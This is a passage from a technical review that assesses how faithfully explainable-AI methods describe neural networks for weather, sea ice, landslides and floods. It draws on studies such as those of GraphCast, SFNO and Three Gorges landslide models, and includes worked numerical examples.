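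Kasteleyn and Lucic did use a masking test in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* They studied Aurora, a large and much more capable neural network that emulates the atmosphere. They used LRP to explain its forecast of the Great Storm of 1987, and the regions with high relevance were consistent with the storm's vertical structure. Masking relevant regions made forecasts 3.31 times worse than masking random ones.

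This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible map alone, but random masking is easy to beat. Much of the atmosphere is calm at any time, and masking a calm area may do little harm to a forecast. A method that marked the windiest places might also have done better than random masking. Comparing the effect of masking the regions LRP ranked high with that of masking equally stormy regions it ranked low would show whether LRP provides information that a weather map doesn't.

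### Daily rainfall and global warming

Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, trained a convolutional network on climate simulations to estimate a year's global average temperature from a map of one day's rainfall. When applied to observations, the network detected a departure from natural variability since the mid-2010s. They concluded that day-to-day rainfall variability over the tropical eastern Pacific and the mid-latitude storm tracks was especially sensitive to warming. If a modeller explained such a network with occlusion, SHAP and integrated gradients, and all three highlighted those regions, the agreement would be convincing only to the extent that the methods are independent.

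Using both SHAP and integrated gradients would probably add little, since they gave almost identical attribution maps in the baseline study, where a network also estimated global temperature from a map. Occlusion is more independent because noisy gradients can't affect it. But if it fills the hidden area with the baseline value, it measures much the same thing as the other two methods.

Agreement about which regions matter is also a lenient standard. Suppose rainfall in two regions, p and q, raises the estimated temperature by

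f = 0.3p + 0.2q + 0.1pq

On a day when both equal 1, with a baseline of zero, the total to explain is 0.6 °C:

| Method | Region p | Region q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| SHAP or integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

All the methods rank p first, so maps of the top regions would look the same. Only the sizes of the scores show that occlusion counted the interaction twice. The three methods would therefore be closer to two independent checks than three. Their agreement would make it unlikely that gradient noise produced the pattern, but it couldn't show whether another network trained on the same simulations would have used other regions.

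### Predicting the movement of Arctic sea ice

Researchers can also use agreement to decide which method to trust. Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* for a convolutional network that predicts a day's movement of Arctic sea ice. Its inputs are maps of the present day's wind and the previous day's ice motion and ice concentration. The data cover 1989 to 2021, and the network was trained on 28 of those years. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.81 with observed motion, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression.

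The researchers tested whether they could trust a global version of LRP. Ordinary LRP explains the predicted motion at one place, so they ran it for 219 places and averaged the maps. They compared the result with permutation importance for the same network and with the share of variance that each input explained in the linear regression. For 17 places, they also compared local LRP with a perturbation test, in which they increased one input at one place by half a standard deviation and recorded how the predictions changed.

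On average over the map, every method ranked wind first, ice motion second and ice concentration third. This fits a 1982 finding by Thorndike and Colony that local wind explained up to 70% of the variability in ice motion over short periods. But the maps themselves disagreed about where each input mattered:

| Method | Model explained | Wind | Previous day's ice motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Linear regression | Strongest in the central Arctic | Strongest in the central Arctic |
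| Permutation importance | Neural network | Stronger near coasts | Stronger near coasts |
| Global LRP | Neural network | Fairly even, slightly stronger along some coasts | Strongest in the central Arctic |

Hoffman and colleagues recommend global LRP as a powerful tool for Earth science because its averages match those of the other methods and the known physics, though they acknowledge regional discrepancies. They did not test LRP on a benchmark with a known answer, or mask its highest-ranked inputs to check whether those mattered most. They therefore tested only whether LRP agreed with the other methods and was physically plausible, and LRP met these criteria only after they averaged over the regions where the methods disagreed.

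The averages themselves may be misleading. At most places, global LRP gave the previous day's ice motion more relevance than the wind. Wind still came first overall, partly because the average covers everything north of 60°N, including land, where wind is the only input that is not zero. Suppose half the map is ice and half is land, with these invented scores:

| | Wind | Ice motion |
|---|---|---|
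| Over ice | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Over land | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Wind ranks first on average, although ice motion ranks first wherever there is ice. Averaging only over areas with ice would have tested more strictly whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) agreed with the other methods.

Wind and ice motion are also strongly correlated, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that LRP may not be able to separate them. They plan to repeat the analysis with wind as the only input. The linear regression is a different model from the network, though it predicts almost as well, so a difference between their maps could come from the models instead of the explanation methods. The researchers trained 15 versions of each model on different years and found that accuracy hardly varied. However, they explained only one version, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations were as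 consistent as the accuracy.

The comparison between local LRP and the perturbation test is more convincing, since both explain the same network but work in different ways. LRP traces one prediction back to all the inputs, while the perturbation test changes one input and measures the effect on all the predictions. For each type of input, influence faded over similar distances in both methods. These distances were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as in the linear regression, which suggests that the network uses information from further away.

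The most useful result came from following up a surprising feature of the maps, which was that LRP and the linear regression both gave relevance to wind over land, where there is no sea ice. The researchers changed the wind at the sites of six land-based research stations and found that the network's predictions for ice offshore changed too. The effect reached less far out to sea for stations further from the ice. This confirms that the network uses wind over land, whatever the faults of LRP. Winds are correlated over long distances, so the network may use the land wind as a sign of conditions offshore, and the result does not mean that wind over land pushes the ice.

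Global LRP also took on the order of 10 million seconds of processor time, about a thousand times as much as permutation importance. With that much processor time, the researchers could have run thousands more perturbation tests, each of which measures an effect on the network directly.

### Gradients and physics-based weather models

All the comparisons so far check explanations against other explanations or general expectations. Weather forecasting offers a more detailed reference to check against, because many physics-based models have an adjoint. An adjoint is a program that works backwards through a forecast to calculate how sensitive one result, such as tomorrow's wind over a city, is to each starting condition.

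Suppose a toy weather model has two variables and advances six hours at a time:

new wind = 0.8 × wind + 0.3 × moisture

new moisture = 0.1 × wind + 0.9 × moisture

One step back, the final wind has a sensitivity of 0.8 to wind and 0.3 to moisture. Two steps back, the adjoint combines the steps:

sensitivity to wind = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.67

sensitivity to moisture = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.51

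Moisture matters more in the longer forecast because it has had time to affect the wind. In a real model the coefficients change with the weather, so the adjoint recalculates them along each forecast.

Higgs and colleagues point out that the gradient of a neural network is the same quantity that an adjoint calculates for a physical model. The software that calculates it applies the chain rule backwards through the network, just as an adjoint does through the physics. A researcher can therefore compare the two gradient maps directly to test what the network has learned. The network's gradient is exact, so any difference from the physical one is not caused by the explanation method.

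### Cyclone Xynthia

Storm Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, used the storm to examine SFNO, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They calculated how the storm's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the weather 36 hours earlier. A 2014 study had already made the same calculation with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

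The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed a thin filament of moisture inside an atmospheric river as the main influence on the storm, and their temperature patterns matched. The network also reproduced an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind off Portugal. Its patterns were smoother than the physical ones, and its peaks were generally lower.

Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative". The two models started from different estimates of the weather, used different grids, and defined kinetic energy slightly differently. The models also used different variables, so the researchers had to compare the network's sensitivity to relative humidity with the physical model's sensitivity to specific humidity. They judged the match by eye, without a score for how close it was.

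They also tested whether the gradient predicts the network's response to realistic changes. They changed the starting conditions in the direction of the gradient by about as much as the ordinary uncertainty in weather observations (at most about 1 m/s of wind or 1 °C). This raised the forecast kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and reversing the changes lowered it by about as much. Moving the changes 20 degrees west, to an area of low sensitivity, had almost no effect. The test avoids the main weakness of masking because the altered weather stays close to weather that could occur. However, they changed every variable at once, so the test doesn't confirm the separate role of moisture.

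Two results fit the physics less well. The network's forecast was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical principle that explains this. The forecast was most sensitive to geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces. Geopotential is closely related to wind and temperature, so the network may get information from it that the physical model gets from other variables. The researchers suggest this partly masks the influence of the other inputs. They found the same dependence on geopotential in two typhoons.

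The close match is stronger evidence than agreement between two explanation methods would be, because the physical adjoint is calculated without using the network. But the adjoint and the network are not completely independent, since SFNO learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with forecasts from a physics-based model. An error common to physics-based models could therefore appear in both maps.

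### GraphCast and NeuralGCM

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, reported a much less favourable comparison. Data assimilation combines observations with a forecast to estimate the current weather. Some forecasting centres use an adjoint to work out how to correct the estimate, so a network with unrealistic gradients could spread the corrections to the wrong places.

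The researchers first checked their gradients by making small changes to GraphCast's input and confirming that the output changed as the gradients predicted. They then compared the forward and backward calculations, which should give the same number when combined with any pair of vectors. With random vectors, the two results matched to 15 digits.

Next they compared GraphCast with MPAS-A, a physics-based model. They chose one point in the core of a jet stream on 1 January 2022 and asked how the temperature there depended on the weather six hours earlier:

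| Sensitivity to | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Wave pattern upstream | Only at the point itself |
| East–west wind | Smooth wave pattern upstream | Similar pattern, but noisier, with a strong signal at the point itself |
| Humidity | Weak pattern upstream | Pattern about ten times as strong, with further signals at other heights |

The signal at the point itself is hard to explain physically, because the jet stream should have carried the air away within six hours. Tian and colleagues found the same fault when they ran the calculation forwards. A small change to the wind in GraphCast was still strongest where it began six hours later, while in MPAS-A no such signal remained.

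NeuralGCM did somewhat better. It solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses neural networks only for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Its gradients had recognisable upstream patterns but were noisy at several heights, especially for temperature. The researchers think the noise probably comes from the neural networks.

MPAS-A is an imperfect reference, particularly for moisture, because its adjoint covers only large-scale air movement and leaves out convection and radiation. GraphCast's gradients include the effects of everything it has learned, so some of its extra sensitivity to humidity could be real. The COAMPS adjoint used for Xynthia is a fairer standard for moisture because it included clouds and convection. The missing processes are less likely to explain the signal that stays in place, since the jet stream should carry it downstream with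 or without them.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they examined different networks and different targets. The Xynthia study averaged kinetic energy over about 500 grid cells, while Tian and colleagues looked at a single point. Averaging removes much of the noise that varies from cell to cell, as adding up blocks of cells did in the sea-surface temperature benchmark. Applying both tests to both networks would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of target.

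### Telling a faulty model from a faulty method

For gradients, these studies provide a way to separate errors in the model from errors in the method, which Sundararajan and colleagues thought was missing. The first step is to change the inputs slightly and check that the network responds as the gradient predicts. If it does not, the gradient calculation is wrong. The second step is to compare the gradient with a physical adjoint. If the gradient passes the first check but disagrees with the adjoint, either the network has learned something unphysical or the adjoint is incomplete. GraphCast's signal at the starting point is an example of the network learning something unphysical, while its sensitivity to humidity could have either explanation.

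Running more explanation methods on GraphCast could not have replaced the second step. Input times gradient and integrated gradients both use the network's gradients, so they could have reproduced the unphysical signal.

An adjoint computes sensitivities, which are different quantities from attributions, so it can't check an attribution directly. For the Lorenz-63 system, Higgs and colleagues converted the physical sensitivities into reference attributions. They think similar references are possible for realistic weather models, but these would be approximate because the models' equations are approximate. To check a SHAP explanation of a storm, a forecaster would also have to choose a baseline state and run the adjoint at many states between it and the actual weather, some of which might be physically impossible.

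## What has comparing methods shown for landslides and floods?

Landslide researchers rarely have a physical reference as detailed as the adjoints that meteorologists used to check GraphCast and SFNO. Physics-based models of slope stability exist, but Tosan, Nourani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science* that using these models at regional scale requires detailed soil and rock measurements, which are rarely available. Many researchers instead use susceptibility models, which learn from the locations of past landslides. Flood researchers map flood-prone areas in the same way.

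### How researchers build a susceptibility model

The usual steps are:

1. Map past events from historical records and satellite images.
2. Pick other places where nobody has recorded an event.
3. Look up the same factors for every place, such as slope, rock type, rainfall and distance to the nearest road.
4. Train a model to tell the two groups apart.
5. Run the model on every cell of a map and use its output as the susceptibility score.

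Picking the non-event places involves a lot of guesswork, because a hillside with no recorded landslide may have had one that nobody noticed. Researchers often choose places some distance from known events. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026), which maps flash-flood susceptibility in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, used five non-flood points for every flood point and kept them at least 1 km from mapped floods.

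The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen event point higher than a randomly chosen non-event point. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC depends heavily on which non-event points are chosen, since steep landslide sites are much easier to tell from flat farmland than from other steep hillsides.

The non-event points also affect SHAP explanations. They change what the model learns, and they can change the baseline, because SHAP often measures contributions against a sample of the training data. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to the landslide score for each degree of slope, and half the data are landslide sites with an average slope of 25°. If the other half are flat places averaging 5°, the overall average is 15°, and a 30° hillside gets a slope attribution of 0.1 × (30 − 15) = 1.5. If the other half are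 hillsides averaging 15°, the overall average is 20°, and the same hillside gets an attribution of 1.0 from the same model.

### SHAP is the usual choice

Tosan and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of geohazards published between 2021 and September 2025, most of them about landslides and floods. They describe SHAP as the de facto standard for explaining models of these hazards. Some researchers add LIME to explain predictions for single places, and a growing number combine several methods. The reviewers excluded studies that gave only a standard importance plot, so comparisons are probably even less common in the field as a whole.

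An earlier review of remote sensing, *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), found much the same in 26 papers on natural hazards. Most used SHAP, and some used LIME, permutation importance or partial dependence, which shows how the average prediction changes as one factor varies. One study used a weighted combination of LIME and SHAP to find which parts of aerial photographs a network used to identify fires and damaged buildings. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Bramm and colleagues, which found that hydrology researchers rely mainly on attribution methods.

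In *On the use of explainable AI for susceptibility modeling*, a typical single-method study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict debris flows and flash floods across China. The network reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and they mapped its SHAP values to show which factors mattered where. Readers can't tell from such a map whether SHAP misdescribes the network in some region.

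SHAP sometimes covers only part of a model. The Himachal Pradesh study combined several models in an ensemble but applied SHAP only to the random forest. Its map of the "dominant factor" in each place therefore describes only the random forest and may not match the ensemble's susceptibility scores.

### Eight models of landslides in the Three Gorges

Chen and Fan (2024), in *Interpretability of Statistical, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning Models for Landslide Susceptibility*, compared eight models and several explanation methods for the area around China's Three Gorges reservoir. They used 10,819 mapped landslides and 11,000 points without landslides, each at least 3 km from the nearest known landslide.

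Three of the models are statistical and need no separate explanation method. They divide each factor into classes and calculate how common landslides are in each class. For example, land below 200 metres had 1.86 times the average density of landslides, while land above 1,800 metres had about 7% of the average.

The other five models are logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest boundary between two groups), XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting), a convolutional network and an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences). Chen and Fan explained all five with SHAP and LIME and also used DeepLIFT on the two neural networks.

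They trained each model twice, once with 19 factors that earlier studies had linked to landslides and once with only nine that they considered direct influences: slope, rock type, vegetation, topographic wetness, peak and average rainfall intensity, and the distances to faults, roads and streams. They chose these nine partly from survey reports of landslide sites.

| Model | Accuracy with 19 factors | Accuracy with 9 factors |
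|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.8447 | 0.8048 |
| XGBoost | 0.8420 | 0.8177 |
| Support vector machine | 0.8364 | 0.7837 |
| LSTM | 0.8314 | 0.7739 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7031 | 0.6487 |

When the number of factors was cut from 19 to nine, the convolutional network made about 40 more mistakes per 1,000 places and became less accurate than XGBoost, but the explanations became more consistent. With 19 factors, SHAP gave elevation and slope high importance in every model, but the order of the other factors varied. With nine, it consistently highlighted slope and rainfall across models.

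SHAP and DeepLIFT still ranked the factors differently. With 19 factors, DeepLIFT ranked terrain roughness and wetness highest for the convolutional network, and stream power, wetness and sediment transport near the top for the LSTM. With nine factors, it ranked rock type and rainfall highest for both networks, so its ranking now matched SHAP's for rainfall but not for slope.

Chen and Fan see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their comparison supports this only in a limited sense, because the more consistent explanations describe different models, and the explanations of the more accurate 19-factor network still conflict.

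Some of the inconsistency between models probably comes from correlated factors, which let equally accurate models rely on different inputs. Chen and Fan checked for this with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one factor's variance that the other factors can predict. All 19 factors had a variance inflation factor below the usual limit of 10. But landform's was 8.98, which means the other factors could predict 89% of its variance, and they could predict 86% of the variance in elevation. A dataset can therefore pass this test even when its factors overlap so much that a model could rely on different ones and make similar predictions.

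A linear regression on the same data shows how much a factor's apparent effect depends on which other factors are included. Landslides became slightly more likely with distance from a stream when the regression included all 19 factors, but less likely when it included only nine. The vegetation index had no significant effect in the larger regression but a highly significant one in the smaller.

Chen and Fan also object that the link between high elevation and fewer landslides doesn't fit the physical process. An explanation that ranks elevation first may still be faithful to the model, because elevation separates landslide sites from non-landslide sites in the data very well. The recorded landslides tend to be on low ground, close to rivers and roads. Dropping elevation makes the model more plausible to an engineer, but it doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about the model that used it.

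### Comparing explanations with a field report

For one landslide, at Wushanping, Chen and Fan compared the explanations with the report of a field investigation. This is a rare outside check. The report identified rock type, slope, peak rainfall and average rainfall as the causes. The explanations of the two neural networks gave these top factors:

| Network and method | Top three of 19 factors | Top three of 9 factors |
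|---|---|---|
| LSTM, LIME | Peak rainfall, elevation, distance to stream | Slope, peak rainfall, vegetation |
| LSTM, SHAP | Elevation, peak rainfall, landform | Slope, distance to fault, average rainfall |
| LSTM, DeepLIFT | Elevation, slope, average rainfall | Slope, rock type, distance to stream |
| Convolutional network, LIME | Elevation, landform, vegetation | Slope, rock type, distance to stream |
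| Convolutional network, SHAP | Slope, sediment transport, distance to road | Slope, peak rainfall, distance to road |
| Convolutional network, DeepLIFT | Slope, peak rainfall, plan curvature | Slope, average rainfall, wetness |

Chen and Fan write that, with 19 factors, only DeepLIFT on the convolutional network identified peak rainfall. But their table also lists it for LIME and SHAP on the LSTM, and for LIME on the support vector machine.

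With nine factors, slope comes first in every list, but the lists for each network have nothing else in common. The average top-3 overlap across the six pairs of methods applied to the same network is 0.28 with 19 factors and 0.33 with nine. Two random lists would have an average overlap of 3/19 (0.16) with 19 factors and 3/9 (0.33) with nine. By this measure, agreement between methods was above chance with 19 factors and no better than chance with nine.

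Some of these differences matter less because peak and average rainfall are closely related. Counting them as one factor would raise the agreement for both sets. One landslide is too little evidence to say which set gives better explanations in general.

The match with the field report improved for a similar reason. Of the 18 factors named in each column, 7 appear in the report for the larger set and 12 for the smaller, compared with about 4 and 8 for random lists. Removing ten factors that the report doesn't mention was bound to improve the match, and Chen and Fan had used other field reports to decide which factors to keep.

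The field report is also hard to use for judging an explanation method, because investigators explain why a slope failed when it did, while a susceptibility model learns why landslides happen in some places and not others. Each factor has one value per place, so the model has no information about the particular storm before a landslide, and a faithful explanation could leave out the storm that caused the failure. The report is still useful for deciding whether the model and the explanation method together can identify causes, which is often what a planner wants to know.

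### Missing landslides

Huang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties in landslide susceptibility prediction modeling*, tested the effect of incomplete landslide records. They treated the existing records for Xunwu County in China as complete, then randomly deleted between 10% and 50% of them. In a separate test, they deleted records only from the south of the county. They trained five types of model and used SHAP, LIME and partial dependence to see how the explanations changed for one of them, the random forest.

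The overall ranking of factors changed only slightly when half the landslides were missing from the data, but the weight of a factor at a single grid cell could change drastically. Opposite changes on different hillsides can cancel out in the overall ranking.

A county-wide ranking may still be reliable when landslide records are poor, but an engineer deciding whether to drain or reinforce one slope needs the local explanation, which is less reliable. To find out how much SHAP or LIME depends on the missing records, the modeller has to delete some of the known landslides, retrain the model and compare the results, as Huang and colleagues did. Running both methods on the same random forest won't show this.

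The location of the missing records also mattered. Random gaps mainly affected local areas of the susceptibility map, while gaps concentrated in the south caused significant bias there. Real records are more likely to have concentrated gaps, because landslides in remote areas often go unreported.

### Combining models for a more stable explanation

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Hybrid Model to Enhance the Robustness of Interpretability*, tried to make explanations more stable by combining three landslide models for Xi'an, China. They used a random forest and two gradient boosting models, XGBoost and LightGBM, with data on 347 landslides and an equal number of random non-landslide points. Slope ranked first in both boosting models, but elevation ranked first in the random forest.

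The hybrid averages the three models' predictions, weighted by AUC, and averages their SHAP values in the same way. When the models have similar AUCs, this is almost a plain average. For instance, AUCs of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87 would give weights of 0.329, 0.333 and 0.337.

To measure stability, the researchers split the data into ten parts, trained on nine at a time, and recorded how each factor's rank varied. They divided the standard deviation of the ranks by their mean:

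| Model | Variation in factor ranks |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.175 |
| Random forest | 0.207 |
| LightGBM | 0.208 |
| XGBoost | 0.240 |

The hybrid's variation was 20% below the average of the three models. If the models' errors were independent, averaging the three should cut the variation by about 42%. The smaller reduction suggests that the models shared many of their errors, which is plausible because all three are built from decision trees and were trained on the same landslides.

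The measure also exaggerates stability because any two of the ten training sets have eight-ninths of their data in common. New landslide records could change the ranks more than these figures indicate. The measure also gives more weight to rank changes near the top. A factor that alternates between first and second place has a variation of 0.33, compared with 0.04 for one that alternates between eleventh and twelfth.

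The hybrid combines models, not explanation methods. As with DASH, the averaged SHAP values can explain the averaged prediction exactly, but here they must first be in the same units, because common software computes them in log-odds for boosting models and in probabilities for random forests. Explanations of the hybrid's predictions were somewhat more stable, but the study did not test whether SHAP was faithful.

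### Errors that no explanation method would reveal

*Machine-Learning Landslide Susceptibility Mapping in Kavrepalanchowk District, Nepal* (Silwal, 2026) checked the data behind a susceptibility map, which consisted of 600 landslide scars and 600 hand-selected non-landslide points. A blind re-check confirmed most of the landslides but found scars at 13 of 44 non-landslide points. If that rate held for all 600 non-landslide points, about 180 of them would have had a landslide.

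Silwal found errors in the input maps too: mixed-up soil columns, a duplicated terrain layer and terrain values that had shifted between training and mapping. These errors were not obvious from the models' accuracy. Four types of model reached AUCs of 0.826 to 0.833 when tested on separate 10 km blocks of land, and an equal-weight ensemble reached 0.840.

A duplicated layer can mislead several explanation methods in the same way. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are two copies of a slope index, r is a rain index, and the model is

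f = 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂ + 2r

On a hillside where every index equals 2, with a baseline of zero, the two copies of slope contribute 3 each and rain contributes 4. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all rank rain first, although slope contributes 6 in total. All four describe the model correctly, but their agreement gives the modeller no reason to look for a duplicate. The soil mix-up is similar, since every method would attribute the effect to whatever label the column had.

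The choice of non-landslide points made the largest difference. When Silwal replaced the hand-picked points with 20 random samples, the ensemble's AUC fell from 0.841 to between 0.703 and 0.753. Changing the minimum distance from known landslides, or how the samples covered the terrain, gave AUCs of 0.701 to 0.772. The original model may have partly learned where a person tends to look for safe ground. SHAP and LIME could then both rank slope first because the person chose flat places.

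A lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean a worse map. Silwal ranked all the land by susceptibility and counted how many landslides held back from training fell in the top fifth:

| Map | Landslides in the top fifth |
|---|---|
| Model with the original non-landslide points | 42% |
| Average over models with random points | 51% |
| Distance to the nearest road, with no model | 52% |

The model with the higher AUC made the worse map, and the map based on roads did slightly better than both models' maps. Roads can cause landslides by cutting into hillsides, but people also notice and record more landslides near roads. An explanation that ranked distance to roads first would be consistent with both a real effect of roads and this recording bias, even if many methods agreed on the ranking.

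Satellite measurements taken after the storm raised the AUC by 0.09, but Silwal excluded them because they contain information from after the landslides. If a modeller had left them in, even a single explanation method might have exposed the problem by ranking them suspiciously high. The disputed labels mattered less, since removing them changed Silwal's main results little.

### Few flood studies compare methods

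Few flood studies run two or more explanation methods on one model, and those that do rarely report a score for how well the methods agree. This is especially true of studies of rainfall–runoff networks, which predict river flow from weather. Tao and colleagues, for example, used only layer-wise relevance propagation to compare their two streamflow networks.

In the EGU article *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, Ford (2026) reports that, when estimating the size of winter floods in UK river catchments, the most important factors could change with the explanation method, the model's settings, the spatial scale or the other factors included. Ford and colleagues then added groups of inputs step by step, such as location, weather patterns, catchment characteristics and rainfall, and compared SHAP values at each step. For instance, longitude might look important in a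 model without rainfall data but lose its importance once rainfall is included. This approach tests whether an input has a role of its own, which applying a second explanation method to the finished model would not do.

*Rapid Identification of Flood Inundation Areas and Dominant Drivers in Compound Floods* applied SHAP and LIME to each of three models of flooding in Norfolk, Virginia, where heavy rain and high tides often coincide. The random forest was the most accurate, at 0.81. The study preferred SHAP because its results were more consistent with real conditions, which the study attributed to SHAP's handling of interactions between rain and tide. This means it chose between the methods by plausibility, and the less plausible explanation could have been more faithful to the random forest if that model had learned an unrealistic role for the tide.

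In a thesis on fifteen floods in five types of landscape, Havakhor compared SHAP, permutation importance and mean decrease in impurity. Mean decrease in impurity measures how much each input helps to separate the groups while a model's decision trees are being built. Havakhor repeated every experiment ten times with new random seeds and training samples, and reports that the methods agreed, but notes that they can rank correlated or unimportant inputs differently. The repeats make it unlikely that the agreement was due to chance, but errors in the flood maps would still affect all three methods.

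Researchers can also merge methods before training a model. For flood susceptibility in Gdańsk, Poland, *From data to decision* combines the rankings from several feature-selection methods to choose the model's inputs, then explains the trained model with SHAP. Combining the rankings may improve the choice of inputs, but it can't correct a misleading SHAP explanation.

Schlegel and Hänsch's study of flood mapping from satellite images found that occlusion maps depend on what fills the hidden area. Their masking test had the same problem. When they hid areas with random noise, the network labelled them all as water, whatever those areas had shown before. They then replaced water with average background and background with average water. This fixed the problem but made the test easier for any map that ranks water first, because replacing the water quickly destroys the network's water prediction.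 In images with only tiny patches of water, the match between predicted and real water fell to about 0.3 after they had replaced just 10% of the image.

### Checking flood explanations with a simulator

In *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked explanations of flood forecasts against simulated floods instead of relying on agreement between methods. They built four models that forecast water levels from rain, storm surge and tide, and calculated exact Shapley values for these three drivers.

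To test whether the models were right about the water, they used a simulator of an artificial coastal drainage network. It calculated each storm twice, with the same history but one change, such as an extra 25.4 mm of rain or a sea level 30 cm higher at the outlet. The researchers made the same change in each model's input and compared the rise in peak water level:

k = median of (change in the model / change in the simulator)

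A k of 1 means that the typical response has the right size, and 0 means that the model typically doesn't respond.

| Model | Extra rain | Higher sea level | Gate, weir and pump settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hybrid of neural network and physics | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned water balance with a neural correction | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned water balance only | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

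All four models learned much of the effect of rain but almost none of the effect of storm surge. Their Shapley values for surge were nearly as inaccurate as those of a model that ignored it. The explanations could still be faithful to the models, which responded very little to surge. Another equally faithful explanation method would have given the same wrong account of surge's effect.

The higher sea level was a hard test because in most storms the rise was larger than 99% of the surges in the training data. Distance was part of the problem for the graph neural networks, since information moves only one junction per layer. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the water-balance models could pass a signal to nearly every affected junction and still responded only next to the outlet.

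Models with similar accuracy also responded very differently to added rain. The graph neural network and the hybrid were almost equally accurate when given the actual rain. But when the researchers added rain, the graph neural network predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulator's peak rose, ten times as often as the hybrid did.

Nobody can rerun a real flood with more rain, so Zheng and colleagues instead checked whether a model's predicted effect of rain or surge fits the difference between forecast and observed water levels. They tested this check on the simulated network, using models they had deliberately given the wrong changes in input. Every model that received only half the change passed a lenient version of the check, and the hybrid passed even when the change was reversed. The graph neural network passed a stricter version for rain, but both water-balance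 models failed it, although their responses were closer in size to the simulator's.

For the six real regions in the study, including canals in Miami and rivers in northern England, the researchers class explanations of individual drivers as "not checkable" and report the simulator results for the same type of model alongside them. Those results come from artificial drainage networks and may not carry over to the real regions. All four types of model learned almost nothing about the gate, weir and pump on the first simulated network, but they recovered more than half of the effect of changing a valve on a second network, which had valves instead of a coast.
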